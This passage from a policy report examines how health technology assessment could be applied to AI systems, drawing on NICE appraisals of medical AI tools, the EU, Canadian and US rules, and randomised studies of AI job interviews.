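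Experience with earlier digital products suggests that funding matters. *Will the New National HealthTech Access Programme Improve Access for Digital Products*, a review of NICE guidance since 2020, found that local services had adopted recommended products unevenly, and that in mental health a favourable recommendation was not enough to give patients equal access. But NICE plans to put only a small number of technologies through the new programme, so a tool for reading tissue samples could get national funding while the maker of an equally good tool for reading eye scans would still have to persuade hospitals one at a time.

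A private employer buys recruitment software with its own money, so no outside payer can withhold funds if an appraisal is unfavourable. A body that appraises this software would need some other source of power.

### What could take the payer's place

| Route | Who could refuse | What they could refuse | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator | Permission to sell a system, or to use it for a named purpose | Needs new law, and inspectors who can find unlicensed uses |
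| Procurement condition | A public buyer | To sign or renew a contract | Does not reach most private employers |
| Liability and insurance | An insurer | Cover, or cover at the normal price | Depends on people discovering that a system harmed them |
| Public register | Nobody | Nothing, although applicants and journalists can object | Someone who needs a job may apply anyway |

A licence would be the most powerful of these. Parliament could forbid employers to rank applicants with software unless a regulator had approved that use. An employer could still do it without approval by writing a page of instructions for a general-purpose model, and the regulator would depend heavily on complaints and whistleblowers to find such cases.

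A procurement condition is easier to introduce, because a government can write one into its own contracts. It would suit policing, where forces spend public money and the Home Office could withhold grants for any system without a favourable appraisal. The contract could also require the supplier to allow testing and give notice of changes. But in hiring, a procurement condition would cover few employers other than public bodies and companies that want government contracts.

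Liability applies after harm has occurred. The employer in the earlier example saves £200,000 a year with software that causes an extra 400 suitable applicants to miss an interview. If the rejections were unlawful and each successful claim cost the employer £10,000, more than 20 of the 400 would have to win their cases before the employer lost money on the software. Most of the 400 may never learn that software rejected them. An insurer could refuse to cover unappraised systems, but it would have little reason to while claims were rare.

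Insurers do have this kind of power in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the health insurance market as a de facto regulator, because patients who want their insurer to pay need a recognised provider and a product on an approved list. But a health insurer, like the NHS, pays for treatment and can refuse to pay before it starts, whereas an insurer that covers an employer against lawsuits pays only when somebody sues.

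The law could also give large employers a reason to want an appraisal. A company that used a system within the scope of a favourable appraisal could cite the appraisal as evidence that it had acted reasonably, while other companies would have to prove this for themselves. Rejected applicants would still need the right to show that the system had treated them unlawfully, or employers could use the appraisal to avoid liability.

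### Who judges AI systems under existing rules

Several governments have written rules that require some scrutiny of high-stakes AI before use. Few of these rules require anyone to assess whether a system is better than what it replaces, and when they do, the assessor is usually the organisation that wants the system.

The EU's AI Act classes many systems for hiring and policing as high-risk, and sets requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Under *Article 43* of the Act, the supplier of a hiring system checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved. Biometric systems such as facial recognition need an outside assessment if the supplier has not fully applied recognised standards. If the system is for the police, a public authority carries out that assessment. Even then, the authority checks the system against the Act's requirements and does not compare it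 with current practice. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and other fields, taking into account how well self-checking works and whether there are enough assessors.

Some organisations must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must contain, including the people affected, the risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. It need not contain evidence of benefit. The organisation must notify a public authority of the results but need not wait for approval. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems, so an ordinary private employer is exempt.

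*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that this duty is only a minimum, and that member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny before public bodies use a system. If so, a country could require a full appraisal of the AI systems its police use without waiting for the EU to change the Act.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.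 *AI Omnibus*, by ECNL, a civil liberties organisation that opposed the delay, warns that suppliers may rush non-compliant systems to market before the duties apply. A hiring tool whose supplier keeps replacing the model might soon lose its exemption, but somebody would have to establish that the replacement was a significant change.

In Canada, federal departments must score their own automated decision systems. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 75. The result puts the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk score. For a system with 90 risk points, the deduction lowers the score from 53% of the maximum (level III) to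 45% (level II).

Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer must also choose the option with the lowest score. On questions about risk, not knowing the answer therefore makes a system look safer, whereas NICE can count missing information against a product.

Canada requires more openness than most governments. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* applies to systems at level II and above. The government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the rules to internal uses such as hiring and required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. Level IV systems have also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, but for other systems the department that wants the system decides.

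The US federal rules are the closest to HTA in content. The Office of Management and Budget sets them in a memorandum to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to jobs. Before using such a system, an agency must state its expected benefit compared with the existing process, summarise the costs and savings, consider the effects on civil rights and plan when to reassess it. The agency must also test the system, monitor it and stop using it if it does not meet the minimum requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

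These rules are weaker on who makes the judgement. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and only needs to have stayed out of the system's development. The official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments but can sign off despite objections. The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements and is also responsible for promoting AI. Smakman and Davies found that giving regulators a duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit, and an official with both roles may face the same conflict.

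| Procedure | Compares benefit with current practice? | Who judges before use? | Can an outsider refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE appraisal of a medicine | Yes | Independent committee | In effect, because the NHS is the main payer |
| EU AI Act: hiring systems | No | Supplier | No |
| EU AI Act: police facial recognition | No | Supplier or public authority, depending on the standards applied | Sometimes, for non-compliance |
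| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | No | Organisation using the system | No |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partly: it asks about reasons and expected performance | Department, with peer review from level II | Only at level IV |
| US rules for high-impact AI | Yes | Agency, with an internal reviewer | No |

The US memorandum already contains most of the questions an appraisal body would ask. Congress could bring it much closer to HTA by giving the reviewer's job to an independent body whose refusals the agency had to respect.

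### Approval on the model of medicines

Some people would go further and regulate AI as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. These two powers strengthen each other. Companies test more thoroughly because they need the regulator's consent, and a company with other drugs in development has good reason to keep the regulator's trust.

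Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple version of this would suit the most advanced AI models. Drug regulators deal with an identifiable product, a manageable number of known companies, and familiar harms, such as liver damage, that they have established ways to measure. A company would also struggle to develop and market a drug in secret. With advanced AI, the product is hard to define, many organisations share in building and using it, and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms. But Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and experience with other rules could help overcome some of these difficulties.

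Appraising a use avoids some of these problems, because the appraisal's scope defines the product and assessors can measure how often a system rejects suitable applicants. But it makes others worse. Thousands of employers could start ranking applicants with a general-purpose model without telling anyone, and an employer that introduces one system every few years has less reason than a drug company to care what the regulator thinks of it.

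Supporters of drug-style regulation also value the evidence it provides on whether products work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made this argument in a 2024 report on lessons from the FDA. Smakman and Davies conclude that voluntary schemes are no substitute for public regulators with enforcement powers. Critics at the R Street Institute and the Cato Institute, two American think tanks that favour free markets, object that approval would delay useful products and protect large companies that can afford the process. Some critics would rather rely on self-regulation and liability. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval already exists alongside these in many industries, so a government can combine them. The objection about delay is harder to answer, and its strength depends on how many products would have to wait.

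The phrase "FDA for AI" returned to American politics in May 2026, but the order that followed in June provided only for voluntary review. Because companies can decline that review, it is not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense.

Vetting a model also differs from appraising a use. A reviewer might test whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whatever most buyers intend to do with it. A model could pass that review and still rank job applicants badly, while one that failed might do little harm in a hospital that restricted it to summarising X-ray reports. Governments could reasonably require both, with the model review first, much as licensing comes before HTA.

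### How many appraisals

NICE had published 21 early-use assessments by May 2025, or about seven a year, and it published another 12 over the following year or so. US federal agencies, by comparison, reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Many of the 3,611 were still only plans. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818.

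| Uses to appraise | Number | Years needed at 7 a year | Years needed at 12 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact uses | 445 | 64 | 37 |
| Deployed or piloted uses | 1,818 | 260 | 152 |
| All reported uses | 3,611 | 516 | 301 |

An appraisal body can work on several systems at once, so the number it can assess depends more on its staffing than on the six months each assessment takes. At NICE's current rate of 12 assessments a year, about six are in progress at any time. To finish 445 in three years, a body would have to complete about 148 a year and work on about 74 at once, roughly 12 times as many as NICE does now.

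The true number of uses is higher. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, private employers and local police. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also does not require agencies to list every use of common commercial products unless it is high-impact. The inventory does not reliably measure growth either. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 in a year, but the agency told FedScoop that this was mainly because it had begun to report research uses (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

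### Making the list shorter

Sorting by risk does the most to reduce the number of appraisals needed. Keeping only high-impact uses cuts the American list by 88%, but agencies decide for themselves which uses qualify. They decided that another 110 did not, although the rules presume uses of those kinds to be high-impact. Many argued that the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Several agencies also changed their entries around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the requirements, and some removed the high-impact label.

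Some of those decisions may be correct, but the test is easy to exploit. A recruiter who reads only the ten applications the software ranks highest could say that she, not the software, chooses whom to interview. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would put more uses on the list. An appraisal body could use it for an initial sort, then decide for itself which uses need a full appraisal and inspect a random sample of the rest.

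The body should also consider whether an appraisal is likely to change anything. The expected value of perfect information for the hypothetical NHS tool was £375,000 a year, so an appraisal costing £100,000 could easily be worthwhile. If one clinic used a similar tool and better information was worth at most £2,000 a year, the clinic could follow a standard checklist instead.

Grouping similar systems would save more time. NICE's 12 recent early assessments covered 89 products, about seven each. If the 445 high-impact uses fell into groups of that size, they would need about 60 assessments, and a body that completed 12 a year would finish in five years. OMB already tells agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with similar risks.

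Federal uses may be harder to group than competing products that do the same job for the same patients. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone reports 215 high-impact uses, including a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice assistant for its call centre. Appraisals also go out of date. If each of the 60 groups needed a new appraisal every three years, the body would have to complete 20 a year just to keep up.

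Agencies could share part of the work. Government Executive counts 102 federal uses of some version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Suppose half the work of an appraisal is a technical assessment of the product and half is a comparison with current practice. Each agency uses the assistant for its own purpose, so the comparisons would have to be done separately. One shared technical assessment and 102 comparisons would take as much work as 51.5 full appraisals. Sharing could never save more than half the work in this example.

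Fees would help pay for more assessors, and NICE already charges companies to appraise their medicines. If an appraisal of hiring software cost £150,000, a supplier with 300 clients could recover the cost by charging each £500. An employer that had written its own instructions for a general-purpose model would have to pay the whole amount, and might prefer to buy an appraised product. A body that depended on fees could become reluctant to reject products from its biggest customers, so it should charge the same whatever the result, and the government should set its budget separately from its fee income.

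Current AI models can also do some of the assessors' work, such as searching for studies, extracting the results and checking an economic model for mistakes. But an appraisal also includes consultation, committee meetings and time for companies to reply. If reviewing and modelling took 10 of the 26 weeks, and AI reduced that to two, the appraisal would still take 18 weeks. Staff time could fall by more, which would let the body handle more appraisals at once. People would still have to check the AI's work, and the body should avoid relying on an AI model made by a company whose product it is appraising.

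### The cost of waiting

People go without a useful system's benefits while it is being appraised. In the earlier five-year example, the NHS would gain an average of £2.5 million, or £500,000 a year, by adopting the hypothetical tool at once. If an appraisal revealed the tool's true value, the average gain would be £875,000 for each year left after the appraisal. A real appraisal removes only some of the uncertainty. If it achieved half of that improvement over immediate adoption, the gain would be £687,500 for each remaining year.

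| Wait before the decision | Gain over five years if the appraisal removes all uncertainty | Gain if it captures half of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | £3.9 million | £3.1 million |
| One year | £3.5 million | £2.8 million |
| Two years | £2.6 million | £2.1 million |
| Three years | £1.8 million | £1.4 million |

Waiting for a perfect appraisal is better than taking the £2.5 million from immediate adoption if the appraisal takes no more than a little over two years. The limit for the less informative appraisal is about 16 months. NICE's usual six months is well within both limits, but a three-year queue would exceed them. An appraisal body that took on more systems than it could handle might therefore do more harm than good, even if all its decisions were correct.

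The figures depend on the tool being good value on average. In the earlier hiring example, software cut wrongful rejections from 80 to 50 of every 1,000 suitable applicants. An employer with 2,000 suitable applicants a month would therefore wrongly reject 360 more people if it waited six months to use the software than if it used it from the start. If the software would instead wrongly reject 110 of every 1,000, the same wait would spare 360 people.

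The body also has to decide what organisations may do while they wait for an appraisal. The EU's exemption allows existing systems to continue unchanged, while the US rules require agencies to stop using high-impact systems that do not comply. Neither default suits every use, and the body could again base its decision on how much harm a mistake would do. If the body missed its deadline for software that only adds people to an interview list, the employer could keep using it and report the results. A police force should wait, however long the queue, before using a system that could lead directly to an arrest.

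## Health care: AI tools that have already been appraised

Health care is the only one of the three fields in which an appraisal body has already made decisions about AI. NICE has allowed some tools into the NHS for a limited time and restricted others to research.

| AI tool | NICE's position | Main evidence NICE still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reads prostate MRI scans | Draft in October 2026: two years' use for five products, more research on two | Performance in routine NHS care, and effect on patients |
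| CaRi-Heart, which predicts cardiac risk from CT scans | Research only since March 2023; reassessment began in 2026 | Effect on treatment, patients' health and costs |
| Software that highlights polyps during colonoscopy | Conditional use | Effect on bowel cancer |
| Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer | Research only in September 2023; since referred for technology appraisal | Accuracy when a clinician uses the software |

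### Prostate MRI

More than 56,000 men in England are diagnosed with prostate cancer every year, and over 10,000 die of it. When a blood test or examination suggests cancer might be present, the hospital usually takes an MRI scan, which one radiologist scores from 1 to 5. Anyone whose scan scores 3 or more should be offered a biopsy. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), the scope for the appraisal, describes several problems with this step. Radiologists are in short supply, their accuracy varies with their expertise, and they usually read scans in the order the hospital took them, not by risk. Between October 2021 and June 2024, only 29% of patients whose referral led to a diagnosis of urological cancer got that diagnosis within 28 days.

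The scope covers people with suspected cancer that has not spread, who are having a first MRI scan and have never had a biopsy. The comparator is a radiologist working without AI, although the NHS was already using three of the seven products. The radiologist makes the final decision in every case. NICE left out screening of people without symptoms, surveillance of known cancers and checks for recurrence.

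Even identifying the products was awkward. NICE had no information on who was meant to use hProstate. It listed another product as Prostate Suite in one table and Prostate Health in the next, and the same product apparently appears as DeepHealth Prostate in the October draft. Part of that product was still awaiting regulatory approval when NICE wrote the scope.

Some tools are unsuitable for certain patients, as ProstatID is for people with metal hip replacements. These implants are common in the early seventies, when men are most often diagnosed with prostate cancer. NICE therefore asked assessors to report how many people each tool excludes. Black men are at higher risk of the disease and tend to get it younger, and NICE also warned that the tools may be less accurate for them if developers' data included too few Black men.

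The outside assessors, from the York Health Economics Consortium, set out their plan in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (Holmes, McCool and colleagues, 2026). They would search for studies published since 2020 and give priority to randomised trials, accuracy studies and prospective comparisons. One reviewer would screen the abstracts, and a second would check a tenth of them. The assessors would discuss weaknesses in the main studies but not formally assess the risk of bias, because NICE does not require that for early use.

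They would also leave out studies of AI reading scans alone, unless they found little evidence on AI and radiologists together. Using AI-only studies in that case is understandable, but the committee would have to guess how radiologists respond to the software. One of the studies in progress, PARADIGM, has a similar limitation, since it tests whether AI is non-inferior to radiologists. An American study is much closer to NICE's question because it compares a radiologist alone, a radiologist with AI, and AI alone, but it covers only one hospital and one of the seven products.

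For the economic analysis, Holmes and colleagues proposed modelling costs to the NHS and social care, including those of biopsies and their complications, under different ways of charging for the software. They warned that they might be unable to quantify the effect of finding and treating cancers that would never have caused harm. That effect could be large. For example, if AI found five more dangerous cancers per 1,000 men, and earlier treatment gained each of those men 0.4 QALYs, the total gain would be two QALYs. If it also found ten harmless cancers, and each of those men lost 0.1 QALYs to needless treatment, the net gain would be only one QALY, half of what a model that left out the harmless cancers would show.

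NICE published its draft on 23 October 2026. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that the committee concluded that the tools could make the reading of scans more accurate and consistent, particularly in places without specialists, but that NICE needed more evidence from routine practice. Under the draft, hospitals could use five of the products with NHS funding for two years, while hProstate and mdprostate need more research first. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, the makers of the five must show how accurate the tools are in real use and how they affect the number of biopsies, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patient outcomes.

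In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan warned against confusing a tool's promising performance on scans with evidence that patients do better. Two years will be too short to show whether the tools improve survival, because almost everyone whose prostate cancer is found at the earliest stage lives at least five years anyway. The companies could show within two years that fewer men have unnecessary biopsies, but NICE would have to rely on other research to link earlier detection to fewer deaths.

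Waiting times could also mislead if they are reported only for patients the software flags. Some hospitals may use the software to move suspicious scans to the front of the queue. Suppose 50 scans are waiting, a radiologist reads ten a day and the software flags 20. The average wait falls from about 2.6 days to 1.1 for the flagged patients but rises to 3.6 for the other 30. A man whose cancer the software missed would be among those who wait longer. The evidence plan should therefore report waiting times for all patients with cancer, including those the software did not flag.

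The companies have not had time to meet these conditions. NICE selected the topic in October 2025 and planned to publish a draft in August 2026 and final guidance in November, but the draft came out two months late and the guidance was still not final in early December. In the meantime, hospitals had begun to use the tools. Four days after NICE selected the topic, Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) reported that NHS England would fund a pilot of Prostate Intelligence at up to 15 hospitals. Urology News' *The future of prostate cancer imaging* describes a trial of QP-Prostate at seven NHS centres. Pilots like these can supply useful evidence, but as more hospitals adopt a tool, fewer remain without it for comparison.

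### CaRi-Heart

CaRi-Heart uses CT scans to estimate inflammation in the arteries that supply the heart. It combines this with other risk factors to predict the patient's risk of dying from heart disease. When NICE first assessed it, in 2023, the assessors found one study of its predictions, using data on 3,912 people in Germany. The tool did better than a model based on conventional risk factors, but British doctors did not use that model. The committee accepted that CaRi-Heart probably improved prediction. It had no evidence on whether the tool changed treatment, helped patients or was worth the money, so it restricted the tool to research.

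Some of the missing evidence is now available. NICE's *Review decision* (2025) describes a British study of 3,393 people in which the tool predicted cardiac deaths, although it seemed to overestimate the risk for people with obstructed arteries. In four NHS trusts, clinicians recorded how they would treat 744 patients, then read the CaRi-Heart reports and recorded any changes. They changed their plans for 45% of the patients, deciding to start statins for 24%, raise the dose for 13%, and add other treatments for 8%. NICE does not recommend the added treatments for that last group, who were already on the highest dose of statins.

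No direct evidence yet shows that patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks because of the test. The 2023 committee had said it would accept a linked-evidence approach, so researchers combined data on how the test changed treatment plans with the results of statin trials. Their model estimated a gain of 0.21 QALYs per patient. At £700 per scan, the cost was £3,244 per QALY, rising to £6,592 in the least favourable scenario they tested.

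These figures are very low by NICE's standards. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, a gain of about 0.035 QALYs would justify the extra cost of £693 per patient, and the model predicts six times that gain. The tool would therefore still be good value even if the model overestimated the gain considerably. However, the main result assumes that patients take all the treatment their doctors prescribe. It also assumes that statins work as well for people CaRi-Heart places in a risk group as for people in the equivalent group in the trials. NICE considers this second assumption uncertain.

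Statin prescribing has also changed since the 744 patients had their scans in 2021 and 2022. In December 2023 NICE made it easier for doctors to prescribe statins to people at lower risk, and almost 900,000 more people received statins or a similar drug in 2023/24 than in the year before. Some patients like the 744 would now get statins without CaRi-Heart, so the tool probably adds less to current care than it would have then, although it is no less accurate.

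In November 2025 NICE decided that the new evidence could change its recommendation, and its *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026) sets out the terms of a reassessment. HCPLive's *CaRi-Heart Receives FDA De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation* (2026) reports that the US regulator authorised the tool in July 2026, when NICE still restricted it to research. As with donanemab, permission to sell the tool did not settle whether the NHS should pay for it.

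Three of NICE's four requests for research, those on prediction, clinical decisions and costs, now have at least partial answers. The results for people from different backgrounds are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the tool works equally well for everyone. NICE deserves little credit for the study of clinical decisions, because the hospitals had scanned those patients before it issued its guidance. The economic evaluation, published in 2025, is more likely to be a response to the committee's request.

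### Chest X-rays, polyps and biopsies

Chest X-ray software is a clearer case of funding coming before evidence. In September 2023 NICE recommended only research on software that looks for signs of lung cancer in X-rays requested by GPs. Its assessors had found no studies that fitted the scope, which required a clinician to read the X-ray with the software's help. Hospitals that already had the software could keep using it alongside a clinician's review, as long as they evaluated it properly.

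A month later, the government shared £21 million among 64 NHS trusts for AI tools, including tools that read chest X-rays. Ministers had announced the fund before NICE published its guidance, which allowed for money from outside the core NHS budget, so the government was not simply ignoring NICE. But the fund spread the chest X-ray software nationally while NICE considered it unready for routine use. Even with the money, about a third of the trusts were still not using the tools in June 2025, according to a study of the programme by Angus Ramsay and colleagues at University College London.

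This software has now been referred for technology appraisal, which could move it from "research only" to guaranteed funding. That would be reasonable if new studies show that patients benefit, but wide use since 2023 is not in itself a reason to guarantee funding.

NICE was more lenient about AI for colonoscopy than for chest X-rays. NICE's *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs* reports clear evidence that AI helps doctors find more polyps, but says the long-term effect on cancer needs more study. The difference seems fair. NICE had evidence of what doctors achieve with AI in colonoscopy, which it lacked for chest X-rays, and removing polyps is an established way to prevent cancer.

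AI that reads prostate biopsies has moved furthest towards guaranteed funding. Health Technology Wales' *Guidance published on AI assisted tools for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2024) found too little evidence to support routine use and asked for research on the technology's effects in real practice. NICE is now considering the same type of tool in a technology appraisal, and its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) sets out the scope. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) adds evidence from the use of one such product, Paige Prostate, in three NHS trusts.

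If NICE recommends these tools, the NHS will have to pay for AI that examines a man's biopsy, but his hospital can still refuse AI that reads the MRI scan he had a few days earlier.

### What the appraisals changed

NICE's decisions have had some practical effects. The prostate committee separated five products from two others that a hospital might have thought equivalent, and made use of the five depend on further evidence. The CaRi-Heart decision has kept the tool out of the core NHS budget. At £700 per scan, adopting it would cost an estimated £2.8 million in the first year and about £76 million over five years, if uptake reached 20%. But if the model is right, patients have gone without a very good-value test since 2023, so the restriction saves money only if the model is badly wrong.

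It is harder to show that NICE's advice changes what hospitals do. Three of the prostate tools were in use before NICE gave any advice on them, and trusts acquired chest X-ray software soon after NICE called for more research. The evidence plans may have more influence on companies, which need a favourable reassessment to keep their NHS customers, but this has yet to be tested by a reassessment of the prostate tools.

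### Adapting the method to AI

Researchers have proposed changes to HTA itself. In 2024 Di Bidino and colleagues published a framework based on a Delphi survey, in which experts rate a list of items over several rounds. They took 45 topics from the standard European model for HTA and added 20 that seemed relevant to AI. The 46 experts considered 48 of the 65 topics critical, including 14 of the 20 new ones. Model accuracy, patient safety and bias in the data were among the highest rated.

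This is good evidence that specialists find the standard list incomplete, but it does not show that a longer list leads to better decisions. The experts rated how important each topic was but did not rate how much work it would take to investigate, and a team with six months for an early assessment could not examine 48 topics in any depth.

MAS-AI, a model that Fasterholdt and colleagues developed in Denmark for medical imaging, is easier to use because it sets the order of the work. Assessors first describe the patients, the technology and any legal or ethical problems. They then examine safety, clinical effects, costs, the organisation of care and patients' experience. A hospital can therefore reject an unsuitable product before paying for a full assessment. Researchers have also applied MAS-AI to software that schedules operations. The benefit of such software would have to come from better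 use of staff and operating theatres, so clinical accuracy, the main concern with an imaging tool, would matter much less.

These frameworks treat AI as different enough from other technologies to need its own form of HTA. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues reviewed the debate over this in 2021. NICE has decided its AI cases mostly on questions it would ask of any technology. CaRi-Heart failed in 2023 because of an unsuitable comparator and missing evidence on treatment and outcomes, which would have counted just as much against a new blood test. The prostate tools are also fairly conventional, since their algorithms do not learn from patients during use. The case for special methods is stronger for products that change often or depend heavily on local settings, and NICE has so far appraised few of those.

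Britain's National Commission on AI in healthcare has concentrated on how regulators should deal with change. Its 44 recommendations would extend regulation to the whole life of an AI product. This could help NICE, because hospitals that report a tool's errors to the regulator could use the same records in an evidence plan. For the prostate tools, though, NICE would also need data on biopsies, waiting times and radiologists' workload, which a safety regulator might have no reason to collect.

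### AI that escapes appraisal

NICE has mostly appraised products with a medical purpose, a manufacturer and an identifiable group of patients. Much of the AI in health care lacks at least one of these. When a hospital buys a tool that writes up consultations, drafts letters or fills appointment slots, it can buy it as ordinary office software.

Such tools can still affect patients. Suppose an AI scribe makes a clinically important mistake in 2% of notes, and doctors correct four out of five of these. A service with 100,000 consultations a year would then have 400 uncorrected mistakes in its records each year. An appraisal would compare that figure with the number of such mistakes in notes that doctors write themselves, which may be higher. Without this comparison, a hospital knows how much typing the scribe has saved but not whether it has made the records more or less reliable.

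Scribes also provide some of the best evidence that clinicians use AI tools against official advice. In June 2025 Sky News reported that NHS England had warned hospitals and GPs about the wide use of transcription tools that did not meet its requirements. The requirements covered matters such as safety and data protection, not value for money, so the staff were not defying NICE. But if NHS England could not stop clinicians from using software that failed its basic checks, advice on whether a scribe was worth buying would probably have had even less effect.

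General chatbots are harder to govern through health technology assessment. A doctor can ask one about a diagnosis without telling her employer, and a patient at home can ask one to explain a scan report. The NHS buys nothing in the second case, so it has no contract to refuse or budget to protect. The comparator is also unclear, because the patient might otherwise have searched the web, phoned a nurse or done nothing.

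NICE could still appraise a chatbot that the NHS offered to patients for a stated purpose, such as deciding whether a symptom needs urgent care. The scope could specify the model version and the existing telephone service as the comparator. But patients could keep asking other chatbots the same questions, and the NHS would see only those who later came in for treatment.

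## Hiring: a trial run of the method

Hiring software has no committee like the one that reviewed CaRi-Heart and the prostate tools, so a trial of the method needs an invented case. Suppose a company that runs call centres wants an AI voice agent to interview everyone who applies for its entry-level customer service jobs. The scope might look like this.

| Part of the scope | Definition |
|---|---|
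| Population | Everyone the company invites to interview, including those who drop out, with separate results by sex, race, age and disability |
| Technology | A named version of the voice agent, its question guide, any cut-off score, and the recruiter who acts on the result |
| Comparator | A telephone interview with a recruiter who uses the same guide |
| Outcomes for the employer | Cost, time to fill a post, and how well new staff perform and how long they stay |
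| Outcomes for people hired | Whether they start the job, and whether it suits them |
| Outcomes for people rejected | Suitable applicants turned down, time spent applying, and access to an explanation and a review |

The company could let the agent hold the conversation and have a recruiter review it and decide. Or it could let the agent score the answers as well, and reject low scorers without anyone hearing what they said. These two uses need separate appraisals, like the two uses of the breast-screening tool, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

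### Letting AI hold the interview

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested the first arrangement on real applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm, PSG Global Solutions, randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard test of language and reasoning. The table covers the 53,660 applications in the first two groups, with counts scaled to 10,000 applications per group.

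| Per 10,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 |
| Still in the job a month later | 462 | 542 |

These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's 6% increase in 30-day retention is for everyone who accepted an offer, including people who never started work. Among those who did start, about 82% stayed for a month in both groups, so AI interviews gave the firm more workers, but those workers did not stay longer. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* incorrectly applies the 6% figure to people who started work.

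The firm also had work for almost anyone who met its standard. A company with 50 vacancies can't hire 12% more people, so it would benefit only if AI interviews helped its recruiters choose better ones. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired, which suggests that those hired through AI interviews were about as good as the others.

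AI interviews were more thorough. Half covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of human interviews. Recruiters also gave higher marks to applicants the AI had interviewed. The recruiters may have had better information, or they may have marked other interviews more leniently than their own, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that an AI interview can reward a style of speaking that has nothing to do with the job. Speaking well is part of call-centre work, so the result might not carry over to warehouse jobs.

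Applicants mostly accepted the AI. When the firm offered a choice, 78% picked it. Of the AI interviews, 5% ended because the applicant would not talk to a machine, and another 7% failed for technical reasons. In a survey completed by only 14% of those invited, 3.3% of applicants in the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, against 6.0% in the human group.

The savings are less certain. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview in a low-wage country at $2.48 and an AI interview at $1.30 to $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest AI price, the company would recover the set-up cost after about 8,500 interviews ($10,000 ÷ $1.18). At the highest it never would, although savings would be larger in countries with higher wages. These estimates leave out the extra time a recruiter needs to review an interview conducted by AI. If $2.48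 pays for a 15-minute interview, about seven minutes of extra review per interview would cancel the saving even at the lowest AI price.

Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended. That is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing the results, because the firm had no role in the analysis and the researchers had registered their design in advance.

### Letting AI score the answers

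Two other randomised studies come closer to the second arrangement. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, gave some recruiters an AI report on each applicant's interview, while others worked from the CV and an automated CV score. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed the shortlisted applicants. Of those chosen with the help of the reports, 46% passed, against 29% of the rest. The estimated difference is 17.5 percentage points, but with a standard error of 8.5 the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 34. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one job, found a difference of 20 points that could be due to chance. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that built the interview system.

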